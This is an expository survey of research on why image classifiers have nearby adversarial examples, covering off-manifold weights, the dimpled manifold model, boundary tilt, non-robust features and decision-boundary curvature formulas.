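If leftover weights are the cause, starting with smaller weights should help. When the starting weights have standard deviation β instead of 1/√d, the off-data part of the gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), again with high probability. Setting β to 1/(d√2) reduces this part to at most 1/√d, so to first order a score of 1 requires a change about as long as the input.

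The other remedy is l2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Nothing else changes the off-data parts of the weights, so after T steps they have shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of their starting length, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. This takes many steps when the penalty is weak. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, values from one of the paper's small experiments, the off-data parts still have 37% of their starting length after 10,000 steps.

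Both guarantees concern the gradient at the input. They don't ensure that the boundary is far away, because the slope could become steeper farther out, where other units switch on. In experiments, Melamed and colleagues trained small networks on seven points on a line in the plane and on 25 points on a flat grid in three dimensions. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding an l2 penalty, did move the boundary much farther from the data in the off-data direction. A five-layer network trained on the seven points behaved similarly.

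They also trained three-layer networks on two sets of 784-dimensional data: points on a 28-dimensional sphere, and MNIST digits projected onto the 32 directions of greatest variance. When the first-layer weights started smaller, projected gradient descent needed a larger perturbation to change a label. Smaller starting weights barely affected attacks restricted to the data subspace, so the remedy removes only the vulnerability that comes from weights left over from initialization.

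### Nearly flat data and deeper networks

Unmodified images do not lie exactly in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 directions for 95% in CIFAR-10. Because the remaining variance is not zero, training also changes the weights in the other directions, and the theorem no longer applies. Each training step changes the weights in a given direction in proportion to the image's component in that direction, so weights in low-variance directions change slowly. After a short training run, much of their random initialisation may remain. Longer training may also fit individual images along those directions, as it did in the weakly regularised SVMs.

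Curved manifolds cause a different problem, because a direction that leads off the manifold at one image may run along it at another, and training on the second image then changes the weights in that direction. The paper leaves open which curved manifolds still produce nearby adversarial examples.

The mechanism persists in fully connected networks of any depth. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector by a combination of inputs, so its components along directions missing from the data stay untrained. But training also changes the later layers, which may amplify or cancel the effect of these untrained components, and the bound on the perturbation does not carry over. Convolutional networks differ more because they apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. The weights that process a black border also process the digit, so they still get trained.

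In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) also studied two-layer ReLU networks and derived explicit relationships between the codimension and the strength of attacks in the l2 and l-infinity norms. The codimension does not affect accuracy on new data from the same space, but it makes normally trained networks more vulnerable to perturbations that leave that space. The size of this effect depends on the norm. For example, if the untrained weights of a linear score have a fixed typical size and dominate the weight vector, quadrupling their number halves the l2 distance to the boundary and cuts the l-infinity distance to a quarter.

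### Covering the tube around the data

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied codimension without assuming anything about how a network learns. They considered the tube of all points within a distance ε of the data manifold. A classifier is robust to changes of up to ε if it classifies every point in the tube correctly. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has only a few.

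They modelled adversarial training as a method that guarantees correct labels inside a ball around each training point and nothing elsewhere. For a fixed number of training points, they proved that the share of the tube inside the balls approaches zero as the codimension rises. For a two-dimensional manifold of area A, with n training points in d dimensions, the share is at most

2πnε² / (dA).

One of their synthetic datasets, PLANES, consists of two parallel squares of side 20, a distance of 2 apart. The 450 training points form grids dense enough that balls of radius 1 around them cover both squares. By the formula, these balls fill at most 3.5% of the tube in codimension 100 and 0.7% in codimension 500. A point at height h above a square is inside a ball only if a training point lies within √(1 − h²) of the spot beneath it. In high codimension, almost all of the tube's volume is at heights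 close to 1, where this distance is close to zero.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, avoids the problem. An input 0.9 above the lower square is 1.1 from the upper one, so it gets the right label if any training point of its own class is within 1.1. The spot directly beneath it can therefore be up to 0.63 from a training point, compared with 0.44 for the ball method with radius 1. For two parallel flat pieces of dimension k, the ball method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points for the same guarantee, or about a thousand times as many when k = 20.

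The theorem compares guarantees, and a real network may well classify points outside the balls correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this by adversarially training networks on PLANES with perturbations of size 1. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, more easily in higher codimensions. Enlarging the training set to 6,498 points helped, but the network remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no errors under the attacks.

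Their other dataset, CIRCLES, consists of two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. They added more and more coordinates that are zero for every point and trained ordinary networks on the data. The ideal boundary stays at distance 1 from both circles however many coordinates are added, but the networks became steadily easier to attack. A likely reason is that the first-layer weights on the added coordinates don't train, because their inputs are always zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no such weights, and it labelled the networks' adversarial examples correctly. High codimension therefore allows the boundary to tilt, but whether it does depends on the learning method.

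Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that 97% of the perturbations on CIRCLES in codimension 10, and 93% in codimension 500, pointed within 10 degrees of the directions normal to the data. Only about 41% of random directions would come that close in codimension 10, so the 97% is evidence that attacks favour off-manifold directions. The 93% is not, because practically all random directions would come that close in codimension 500.

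On MNIST, an l-infinity attack of size 0.5 targeting an adversarially trained network reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours still classified 78% of the images correctly. An attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool that classifier, but the altered digits began to look like the digits they were misclassified as.

These theorems hold for classifiers of any depth, so they can't show what a deep network in particular does outside the balls. Data that vary slightly in every direction have no codimension in the strict sense, but the covering argument should still hold approximately if the total variation off the manifold is much smaller than ε. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove a version of the nearest-neighbour guarantee for noisy samples. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) contrasts this work with the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, where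 the codimension was 1 and the adversarial examples lay on the data manifold.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a shape for the whole boundary. In their model, training first brings the boundary very close to the image manifold and almost parallel to it, then makes shallow dents, or dimples, in the boundary to put each training image on the correct side. The boundary passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other, where "above" and "below" are directions off the manifold.

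The argument for this shape is informal. If the boundary starts well above a region that contains both classes, all the images there get the same label, so training pulls the boundary down towards the misclassified images and leaves it in place near the others. If it starts below, training pulls it up. The boundary therefore mostly moves towards the manifold. Shamir and colleagues add that networks develop steep slopes at right angles to the manifold because these let shallow dents separate neighbouring images. Steep slopes also put adversarial examples close to the images. In this account, adversarial training deepens the dents, which makes training harder and can reduce accuracy.

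The model also offers an explanation for a surprising experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. They trained a second network only on adversarial examples made for a first, each labelled with the wrong class it was designed to produce, and the second network still classified many ordinary images correctly. If the first network's boundary runs ε below each image of class A and ε above each image of class B, the adversarial examples made from class A lie about 2ε below the originals and carry the label B. If the second network's boundary runs ε above these examples, it is ε below the originals, where the first boundary was.

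In experiments with points on a line in the plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions, the boundary visibly moves towards the data within a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then forms dents. The evidence from real images is less direct. For a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, and one cannot infer the boundary's shape from distance alone.

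Shamir and colleagues also measured the direction of adversarial perturbations relative to the image manifold, which they approximated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. They then restricted attacks to the manifold and recorded how much larger the perturbations had to be than in unrestricted attacks. The ImageNet figures are for photographs of goldfish and white sharks.

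| Images | Manifold dimensions | Length ratio, adversarial | Length ratio, random direction | Distance ratio, on-manifold attack to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7.00 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.70 |

The two adversarial columns are nearly the same, as they would be if the network's score were close to linear over such short distances, so they largely measure the same angle. The perturbations point off the manifold more than a random direction would on CIFAR-10, but less on MNIST and ImageNet. This is weak support for the claim that networks develop especially steep off-manifold slopes. The boundary is still heavily tilted. The ratios would be 1 if it depended only on differences along the manifold, and a ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a tilt of about 80 degrees.

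The approximate manifold was also rather far from the images. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, whereas unrestricted attacks crossed the boundary at distances of about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15, respectively. The experiment can indicate the boundary's orientation, but not whether the boundary follows the true manifold as closely as the model predicts.

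Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine learning papers on YouTube, disputed the dimpled manifold model in a 74-minute video in June 2021. The video's description in Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* links to his replication code and lists a rival "stretchy feature model". He also cautions there that he is not an authority on the subject. The revised paper does not respond to the video.

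### Dimples compared with tilt

Shamir and colleagues regard tilting as describing the simple case of two clusters. They say it appears in their two-dimensional experiment when one zooms in on the space between two points. The boundary there goes from below one image to above the next, crossing the manifold at a shallow angle.

The two accounts differ farther from the crossing. A flat boundary tilted by 72 degrees is 0.31 from a data point at distance 1 from the crossing and 3.1 from one at distance 10, while a dimpled boundary stays close to both points. The dimpled model therefore better explains adversarial examples near images that are nothing like the other class.

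The papers also propose different causes. Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting, while Shamir and colleagues say that steep off-manifold slopes make training easier. Neither cause is necessary in the setting of Melamed and colleagues, because the off-data weights have their full size before training starts and training cannot enlarge them. Their small networks reached the same minimum score on the training points with smaller starting weights, which suggests the steep slope was not needed to fit those points. However, seven or 25 points are easy to fit, and dense data with many alternating labels might require a steep slope.

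### Non-robust networks without flat directions

Other theorems show that gradient descent can produce non-robust networks even when every weight is trained. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. This training tends towards networks that maximise the smallest score on the training data relative to the size of the weights. Maximising this relative score also maximises the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example in a linear classifier without an offset, but not in a two-layer network. In the settings they studied, every network that meets the conditions for maximising the relative score is vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, even though robust networks exist that classify the training data correctly.

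The theorem assumes that the training inputs are limited in number and nearly at right angles to one another, and that training continues forever. As Melamed and colleagues point out, it establishes adversarial examples only for the training inputs.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for clustered data, and its proof also covers new inputs. The networks have more weights than they need, but gradient flow avoids harmful overfitting, so they classify new data well. They are still not robust, although robust networks exist for the same data. This counts against overfitting as a general explanation of adversarial examples, at least if overfitting means a higher test error. The result fits Tanay and Griffin's definition of type 2 adversarial examples, which a different classifier could avoid without making more errors.

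*Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses training on similar data and identifies a cause: gradient descent averages the features of several clusters instead of learning each one separately. For example, suppose there are two classes of 25 clusters each, with all 50 centres at right angles to one another and at distance R from the origin. A classifier that compares an input with the nearest centre of each class has its boundary 0.71R from every centre. A classifier that sums the input's inner products with all the centres of one class and subtracts those with the centres of the other has its boundary only 0.14R from every centre. The shortest perturbation that crosses this second boundary changes the input slightly along the directions of all 50 centres.

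Within any one cluster, the data vary little along the other 49 centres, so the averaged boundary looks tilted from inside that cluster. Across the whole dataset, however, the labels depend on these directions. Projecting the data onto their main directions of variance, or shrinking the starting weights, would therefore not remove such adversarial examples. The proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer and require clearly separated clusters or nearly perpendicular inputs. Photographs do not generally meet these conditions.

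## Experiments that look for tilting in deep networks

Tanay and Griffin's conjecture implies that a deep network's boundary tilts along low-variance directions, that overfitting causes this tilt, and that a network with a less tilted boundary could be just as accurate. Several experiments have supported one of these claims while undermining another.

### Weight decay in a small network

If overfitting tilts the boundary, stronger regularisation should straighten it. Tanay and Griffin extended their argument about SVMs to ReLU networks, where the length of the gradient at an image replaces ‖w‖. Weight decay (l2 regularisation) keeps the gradient short, so training can still lower the loss by moving the boundary away from images that are already correctly classified.

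To test the idea, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, twice on MNIST, once with a weight decay of 0.0001 and once with 0.1. The heavily regularised network had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the other, and its training error was about the same as its test error. They then altered one image of each digit until the network classified it as the next digit. Before doing this, they rescaled the logits to give both networks the same median confidence, because small weights make a network less confident, which could make an attack look harder than it is. The heavily regularised network needed larger perturbations, and these made more sense to a human observer.

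One network was both more accurate and harder to fool than the other, as the definition of type 2 requires. But the comparison covers only ten images and two networks, and Tanay and Griffin did not measure tilt. Weight decay also shrinks any weights that the data leave untrained. With these settings, those weights would keep about 99.5% of their starting size under the light decay and less than 1% under the heavy decay. Removing them could explain some of the gain without any change in overfitting, although a convolutional network has few such weights.

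The benefit may not extend to larger networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried l1 weight decay, which penalises the absolute values of the weights. A coefficient of 0.0025 left their network stuck above 5% training error, and smaller coefficients didn't help. Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay helped less as networks became more non-linear. They still suspected that modern networks are under-regularised, because they are overconfident, can fit random labels and are vulnerable to small attacks. But that vulnerability is what under-regularisation is supposed to explain. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues that weight decay is sounder than adversarial training, but its analysis is for linear models.

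### Where adversarial perturbations point

If a boundary is tilted, the shortest path across it should leave the data manifold. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) looked for this in convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained a VAE-GAN, which compresses and reconstructs images. They estimated an image's distance from the manifold as the distance between the image and its reconstruction.

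On all three datasets, adversarial examples made for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the data manifold than those made for ordinary networks. Training against stronger attacks brought them even closer. Kim and colleagues propose that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt the gradient would point along the manifold.

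The measurement is better evidence about the direction of an attack than about the nearby boundary. The perturbations had an l2 length of 12 with pixel values from −1 to 1, which is 6 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is longer than the perturbations that moved almost all the 3s and 7s across a linear SVM's boundary. The VAE-GAN also reproduces only the kinds of detail it has learned, so an image can be far from its regenerated version without being far from the true manifold.

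Kim and colleagues tested the tilt explanation itself only on a two-dimensional problem with two elongated clusters. An ordinary network had a tilted boundary. Adversarial training straightened it, and training with a stronger attack straightened it more. The ordinary network classified every test point correctly despite its tilt. The paper's printed settings give both clusters the same mean and a covariance matrix that no distribution can have, so a reader would need the published code to repeat the test.

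Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, agree that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. In their *Supplementary Material* (2019), they add that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. They conclude that robustness to on-manifold examples is essentially good generalisation, while robustness to ordinary adversarial examples is independent of generalisation. If they are right, the off-manifold part of the conjecture holds but the proposed link to overfitting does not, at least when overfitting means poor results on new images.

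The timing of the tilt gives better support for a link. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) tracked how much of a network's gradient lies along the manifold during training. This share started at chance level, rose rapidly in the early steps, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Leftover starting weights cannot explain the later fall, because they are present from the outset, so training itself must add off-manifold slope. But fitting the labels closely is not the same as overfitting, since some of what the network learns late in training may also help it classify new images.

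### Penalising gradients that leave the data

If tilt causes the vulnerability, forcing a network's gradient to lie along the data should make the network less vulnerable. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proves that, for small random noise, a network's gradients are aligned with the data manifold if and only if the network is more robust off the manifold than overall. This result concerns only relative robustness, so a network with perfectly aligned gradients may still be so steep along the manifold that small changes there alter its answers.

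Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, tried such training on simplified digits. They projected the MNIST images onto 28 directions of high variance, which left the other 756 directions with no variance at all. They then trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 1,568 units and added a penalty to the loss of some of them:

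α ‖∇f(x)‖ / ‖P∇f(x)‖,

where P projects the gradient onto the 28 directions and α sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio is 1 when the gradient lies entirely within the data's subspace, and about 5.3 when it points in a random direction.

Adversarial training alone made the gradients more aligned than those of an ordinary network, though slightly less than the penalty did. The penalty improved accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, but under projected gradient descent the improvement was too small for Geyer and colleagues to call the networks robust. Adversarial training worked far better against both attacks. The paper's abstract reports improved robustness to gradient-based attacks without mentioning how small the improvement was under projected gradient descent. *Persistent Classification* (2024) describes the same test with the same pattern of results.

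Geyer and colleagues suggest that a flat model of the manifold protects only against a linear attack. Another possible reason is that the penalty acts on the gradient at the training images. A short distance away, the gradient may point off the manifold again, and projected gradient descent recalculates it at every step. The rest of the vulnerability could lie along the 28 directions. In the paper's example, an attack on a network trained with the penalty visibly turns a 2 into a 3.

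The experiment can't show that overfitting causes tilt, because the 756 empty directions contain nothing to fit. Any slope there comes from the leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues studied, and the penalty makes training shrink them. Most of the vulnerability to the stronger attack remains after they shrink.

### Margins in different frequency bands

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2020) measured the margin, the distance to the boundary, in many separate groups of directions. The groups came from the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). A version of DeepFool restricted to one frequency band at a time measured the margin in each. Natural images vary mostly at low frequencies, so the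 high frequencies roughly correspond to low-variance directions, although the paper did not measure the variance. If networks tilt along low-variance directions, their margins should be small there.

LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, showed the reverse, with small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high ones. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, margins were similar at all frequencies, which means the network responded about as steeply to fine detail that hardly varies as to broad patterns that vary a lot. The CIFAR-10 result therefore gives the tilt account some support, but the results on the other two datasets count against its simplest version.

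To test whether the architecture caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and retrained the networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of margins swapped too. LeNet's test accuracy on MNIST went from 99.35% to 99.34%. The position of the boundary therefore depends on where the data contain useful patterns, not only on a built-in bias toward certain frequencies.

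They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping a 16 by 16 block of the 32 by 32 frequency components. A network trained on these images had large margins at high frequencies. A network trained first on ordinary images and then briefly on the filtered ones did too, so the later training had pushed away a boundary that was once close. From the theorem about leftover weights, one would expect small margins in directions that the training data lack, but the theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer, and these were convolutional networks trained with weight decay.

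From these results, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues claim that networks create boundaries only along directions that separate the classes in the training data. One of their synthetic tests shows that a network can use such a direction without overfitting, even if it has low variance. The points had 100 coordinates. The two classes alternated in stripes 10 units apart along one direction and differed by a small shift along another, and either pattern was enough to classify every point. The network used the stripes when the shift was very small, but switched abruptly to the shift once its size parameter passed 0.5.

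A boundary midway between stripes is 5 units from the points on either side. At the switch, a boundary based on the shift is at most about 0.5 units from them. The network moved its boundary at least ten times closer to the data, along a direction of much lower variance, although a safer boundary was available. Its test accuracy was 100% before and after, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note rules out overfitting. They conjecture that training tends to produce boundaries that keep all the examples of a class in one connected region, if possible joined by straight lines. The resulting adversarial examples resemble type 2, since avoiding them would not have reduced accuracy, but they have a different cause.

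In another synthetic test, only one of 100 directions separated the classes, and the rest contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers and no explicit regularisation had a median margin of 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 across the other 99 together. To first order, its boundary was tilted by about 11 degrees, compared with about 4 degrees for logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the same data. Tanay and Griffin's hard-margin SVM tilted far more, but it had spoiled images to fit. The network had none, so little in this test would cause it to overfit.

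A small margin alone cannot show whether a direction separates the classes in general or only happens to separate the training images. One experiment directly addresses this distinction, which matters for the overfitting claim.

### Learning from adversarial examples with wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used a relabelling experiment to test whether the patterns in adversarial perturbations also occur in ordinary images of the target class. Shamir and colleagues later set out to explain this experiment.

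1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one. (A random choice can occasionally pick the correct class.)
3. Alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class. For CIFAR-10 the change had an l2 length of at most 0.5, or about two 8-bit steps per value if spread evenly.
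4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog may now carry the label "cat".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
6. Test the new network on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

The restricted version of ImageNet in the table groups related classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training images for the new network | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
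|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class set by the rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned only the patterns people see would score even lower, because it would learn to label every dog as the next class. The new network must have learned other patterns from the perturbations, and these also help to classify unmodified images that neither network was trained on. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, meaning that they predict the class but a small change to the image can reverse them.

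The overfitting account predicts a different outcome. If the first network's boundary tilted along directions that happened to separate some training images, the perturbations would consist mainly of accidental patterns unrelated to the classes of new images. A network that learned those patterns would classify new images little better than chance. Ilyas and colleagues explicitly draw this contrast with Tanay and Griffin.

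The argument assumes that the new network does not copy the old one. For example, a linear classifier might have a weight vector w that is mostly an accidental direction z plus a small useful part v, with each perturbation running along w towards a randomly chosen label. Subtracting the average image for one label from the average for the other recovers w, so a nearest centroid classifier would inherit the first classifier's accuracy, however badly the first had overfitted. A classifier that relies on the most consistent signal would instead learn z, because the images otherwise vary little along z, and would be close to guessing on new images. The result is therefore strong evidence against overfitting only if deep networks learn in the second way. Several other architectures also learned useful patterns from the altered images, which makes literal copying of weights unlikely but does not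 show that deep networks learn in the second way.

A control experiment supports the interpretation in terms of non-robust features. When the perturbations for CIFAR-10 came from an adversarially trained network, the new network's accuracy was only 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with the fixed rule, where it had mostly learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. Relabelling slightly altered images is therefore not enough to produce the main result. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that, with random targets, a little visible information about the target may leak into the perturbations. With the fixed rule, visible information points to the wrong class, so leakage is a less likely explanation for the 43.7%.

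They also constructed a training set that preserves only the features used by an adversarially trained network. An ordinary network trained on this set classified 85.4% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 48.2% under attacks of l2 size 0.25. An ordinary network trained on the original images scored 95.25% and 4.49%. Changing the training images made the network much more robust without adversarial training or new regularisation, although the new images carry information from a network that was already robust.

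None of this shows that every adversarial example exploits a useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images. Overfitting might still explain those examples.

### Low-variance directions that carry class information

A defender of the tilting account could accept the relabelling result but argue that a direction along which images hardly vary may still separate the classes, if the little variation there closely follows the label. Tilting the boundary along that direction would then improve accuracy on new images, and the adversarial examples would be type 1.

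The theoretical model in the paper by Ilyas and colleagues shows how this can happen. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the most accurate classifier has the weight vector Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates vary independently, each weight is the mean divided by the variance, so a low-variance coordinate can receive a very large weight. For example, if μ = (1, 0.1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05, the weights are 1 and 40, and the boundary is tilted by 83 degrees from that of the nearest centroid classifier. The most accurate classifier has an error rate of 1.3%, against 16% for the nearest centroid classifier, but its boundary is eight times closer to the class means. The weights follow from the true distributions, so the tilt is not a result of overfitting.

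In this model, adversarial training replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ falls as the permitted perturbation grows. The replacement inflates small variances the most, in relative terms, and so reduces the weight on low-variance coordinates. With λ = 100, the tilt in the example falls to 75 degrees and the boundary moves about twice as far from the means, while the error rate rises to 6%. Kim and colleagues' two-dimensional result is a special case of this theory, according to Ilyas and colleagues, who add that its exact form does not hold in higher dimensions.

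Real images carry class information in directions of low variance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies from MNIST, and a network trained on the rest still reached 98.71% test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on a mixture of filtered images scored 57.29% on those that contained only high frequencies. Discarding useful information should also reduce accuracy. Training without the high frequencies reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 93.0% to 89.7%, and adversarial training reduced the accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' network from 95.3% to 90.8%. The second drop is weaker evidence for type 1, since adversarial training may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

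The reply fits CIFAR-10 better than the other datasets. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST images largely ignored high-frequency information, and on both MNIST and ImageNet the boundary was closest at low frequencies. However, frequency is only a rough guide to variance, because some combinations of low-frequency patterns may have low variance. Settling the question would require measuring both how much images vary along the adversarial directions and how well that variation predicts the class of new images. The frequency experiments address the first part, and the relabelling experiments address the second.

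The reply also keeps the conjecture's geometric claim by dropping overfitting as the general cause. The remaining claim is that the boundaries of ordinary networks often face partly away from the data, and that adversarial training turns them back towards it. Overfitting may add to the tilt, as it probably did in the lightly regularised LeNet, but it does not explain tilting in general, since boundaries also tilt along directions that help networks classify new images. Some adversarial examples of deep networks are probably not type 2, because removing them seems to reduce accuracy.

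## What curvature is and what theorems say it does to robustness

Tilt is the direction the boundary faces at a point, and curvature is how fast that direction changes along the boundary. Several theorems connect curvature with robustness, but in some of them "curvature" means the bending of the boundary, and in others it means the bending of the loss or of the logits.

### From a circle to a decision boundary

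A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, so smaller circles bend more sharply. A straight line has zero curvature. For any other smooth curve, the curvature at a point is the curvature of the circle that best fits the curve there.

A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. The plane that contains a direction v and the surface's normal, which is the direction perpendicular to the surface, cuts the surface along a curve. The curvature of that curve is the normal curvature in direction v. On a pipe of radius R, the normal curvature is 1/R around the pipe and zero along its length. At an angle θ to the circumference it is cos²θ/R, or 1/(2R) at 45 degrees.

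At each point, a surface in a space of d dimensions has d − 1 principal directions at right angles, which include the directions of greatest and least curvature. The principal curvatures are the normal curvatures along these directions, and they determine the curvature in every other direction. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a decision boundary in the space of these images has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Their average, the mean curvature, can be close to zero even if the boundary bends sharply in a few directions.

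Curvature also has a sign, which here is positive where the boundary bends toward the image, like the surface of a ball with the image inside, and negative where it bends away. Paiton and colleagues note that at the boundary point nearest to an image, the radius of a positive curvature can't be smaller than the margin, because otherwise another part of the boundary would be closer.

### The formula and a test on a sphere

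As before, F = f_i − f_j, where j is the image's class and i is a rival class, so F is negative at the image and positive just beyond the boundary. At a boundary point, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary and points away from the image, and n = ∇F/‖∇F‖ is the unit vector in that direction. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, so for a unit vector v, vᵀHv measures how fast the slope of F changes along v.

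Start at the boundary point and move a short distance t along the tangent direction v and a distance s along n. To second order,

F ≈ ‖∇F‖ s + ½ t² vᵀHv.

The boundary is where F = 0, which gives

s = −½ (vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖) t².

At a distance t along its tangent, a circle of radius R departs from the tangent by about t²/(2R). Matching this to the decision boundary's departure from its tangent plane gives the normal curvature vᵀHv/‖∇F‖, where F is the function that is zero on the boundary, H is its Hessian and v is a unit tangent vector. If F is negative on the image's side, the boundary bends toward the image when this curvature is positive.

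The matrix P = I − nnᵀ removes the normal component of any vector and thus projects it onto the tangent space. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of

PHP / ‖∇F‖,

apart from one zero eigenvalue that belongs to the normal and isn't a curvature. Exchanging the two classes reverses every sign, so curvatures from different papers are comparable only after one has checked which class each paper subtracts.

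We can check the formula on a sphere of radius R, which has curvature 1/R in every tangent direction. The sphere is the zero set of F(x) = ‖x‖² − R². The gradient is 2x, which has length 2R on the sphere, and H is 2I, so the formula gives 2/(2R) = 1/R in every tangent direction.

Without the division by ‖∇F‖, the result would be 2 for a sphere of any radius. If P used ∇F instead of n, the tangent directions would still give 1/R, but the normal direction would give (1 − 4R²)²/R instead of zero. That is 9 for R = 1 and about 15,900 for R = 10.

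### A dispute over earlier formulas

Paiton and colleagues claim that earlier formulas for boundary curvature were wrong and that theirs is uniquely correct. They are partly right, since two earlier papers each print an error in the formula. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) correctly divides by the gradient's length but defines P with the unnormalised gradient. It describes P as the projection onto the tangent space, which is true only if the gradient is normalised, so this may be a slip of notation. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) does not divide by the gradient's length. This omission does not change the signs or order of the curvatures at any one boundary point, but it distorts comparisons between points where the slope of F differs.

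However, Paiton and colleagues also reject the correct formula, which they attribute to a 2016 paper by Ben Poole and colleagues. In their sphere test, its average error was 0.5 for a circle of radius 1 and 0.1 for a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. In every row of the test, the error equals 1/R divided by the number of dimensions. Comparing all the eigenvalues with 1/R would give this average, because the zero eigenvalue that belongs to the normal is off by 1/R and the others are exact.

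Their own derivation supports the older formula. Before choosing coordinates, they derive the Hessian divided by the gradient's length for tangent directions, with a minus sign from the choice of normal. The errors they report for the unnormalised version also don't match its printed formula. For a circle of radius 1, they report an average error of 24, but the formula gives 0 for the tangent and 8 for the normal, an average of 4.

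For their measurements, Paiton and colleagues write the last coordinate of a boundary point as a function g of the others, and need the second derivatives of g. For any two of the other coordinates, a and b, the standard result is

∂_ab g = −(1/∂_d F) [ ∂_ab F + ∂_ad F ∂_b g + ∂_bd F ∂_a g + ∂_dd F ∂_a g ∂_b g ].

Swapping a and b leaves this expression unchanged, as it must for any smooth function. The equation printed by Paiton and colleagues lacks this symmetry because it has ∂_bd F in both middle terms. The sphere test can't detect the mistake because all the mixed second derivatives of ‖x‖² are zero. The mistake also has no effect if one first rotates the axes so that the last one lies along the gradient, since the first derivatives of g are then zero. Paiton and colleagues suggest a change of axes for numerical stability, so their published measurements may well be sound.

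### Networks made of flat pieces

The formula uses second derivatives, but a ReLU network has no useful ones. Its logits are linear within each of many small regions, so H is zero inside a region and undefined where regions meet. The decision boundary is therefore made of flat pieces and bends only where they join.

A regular polygon with 100 sides around a circle of radius 1 has the same problem. Its outline turns by 0.063 radians at each corner and is straight in between. Measured over steps of length 0.001, its curvature is about 63 where a step crosses a corner and zero everywhere else. A step of length 1 crosses 15 or 16 corners, so the measured curvature is close to 1, the curvature of the circle.

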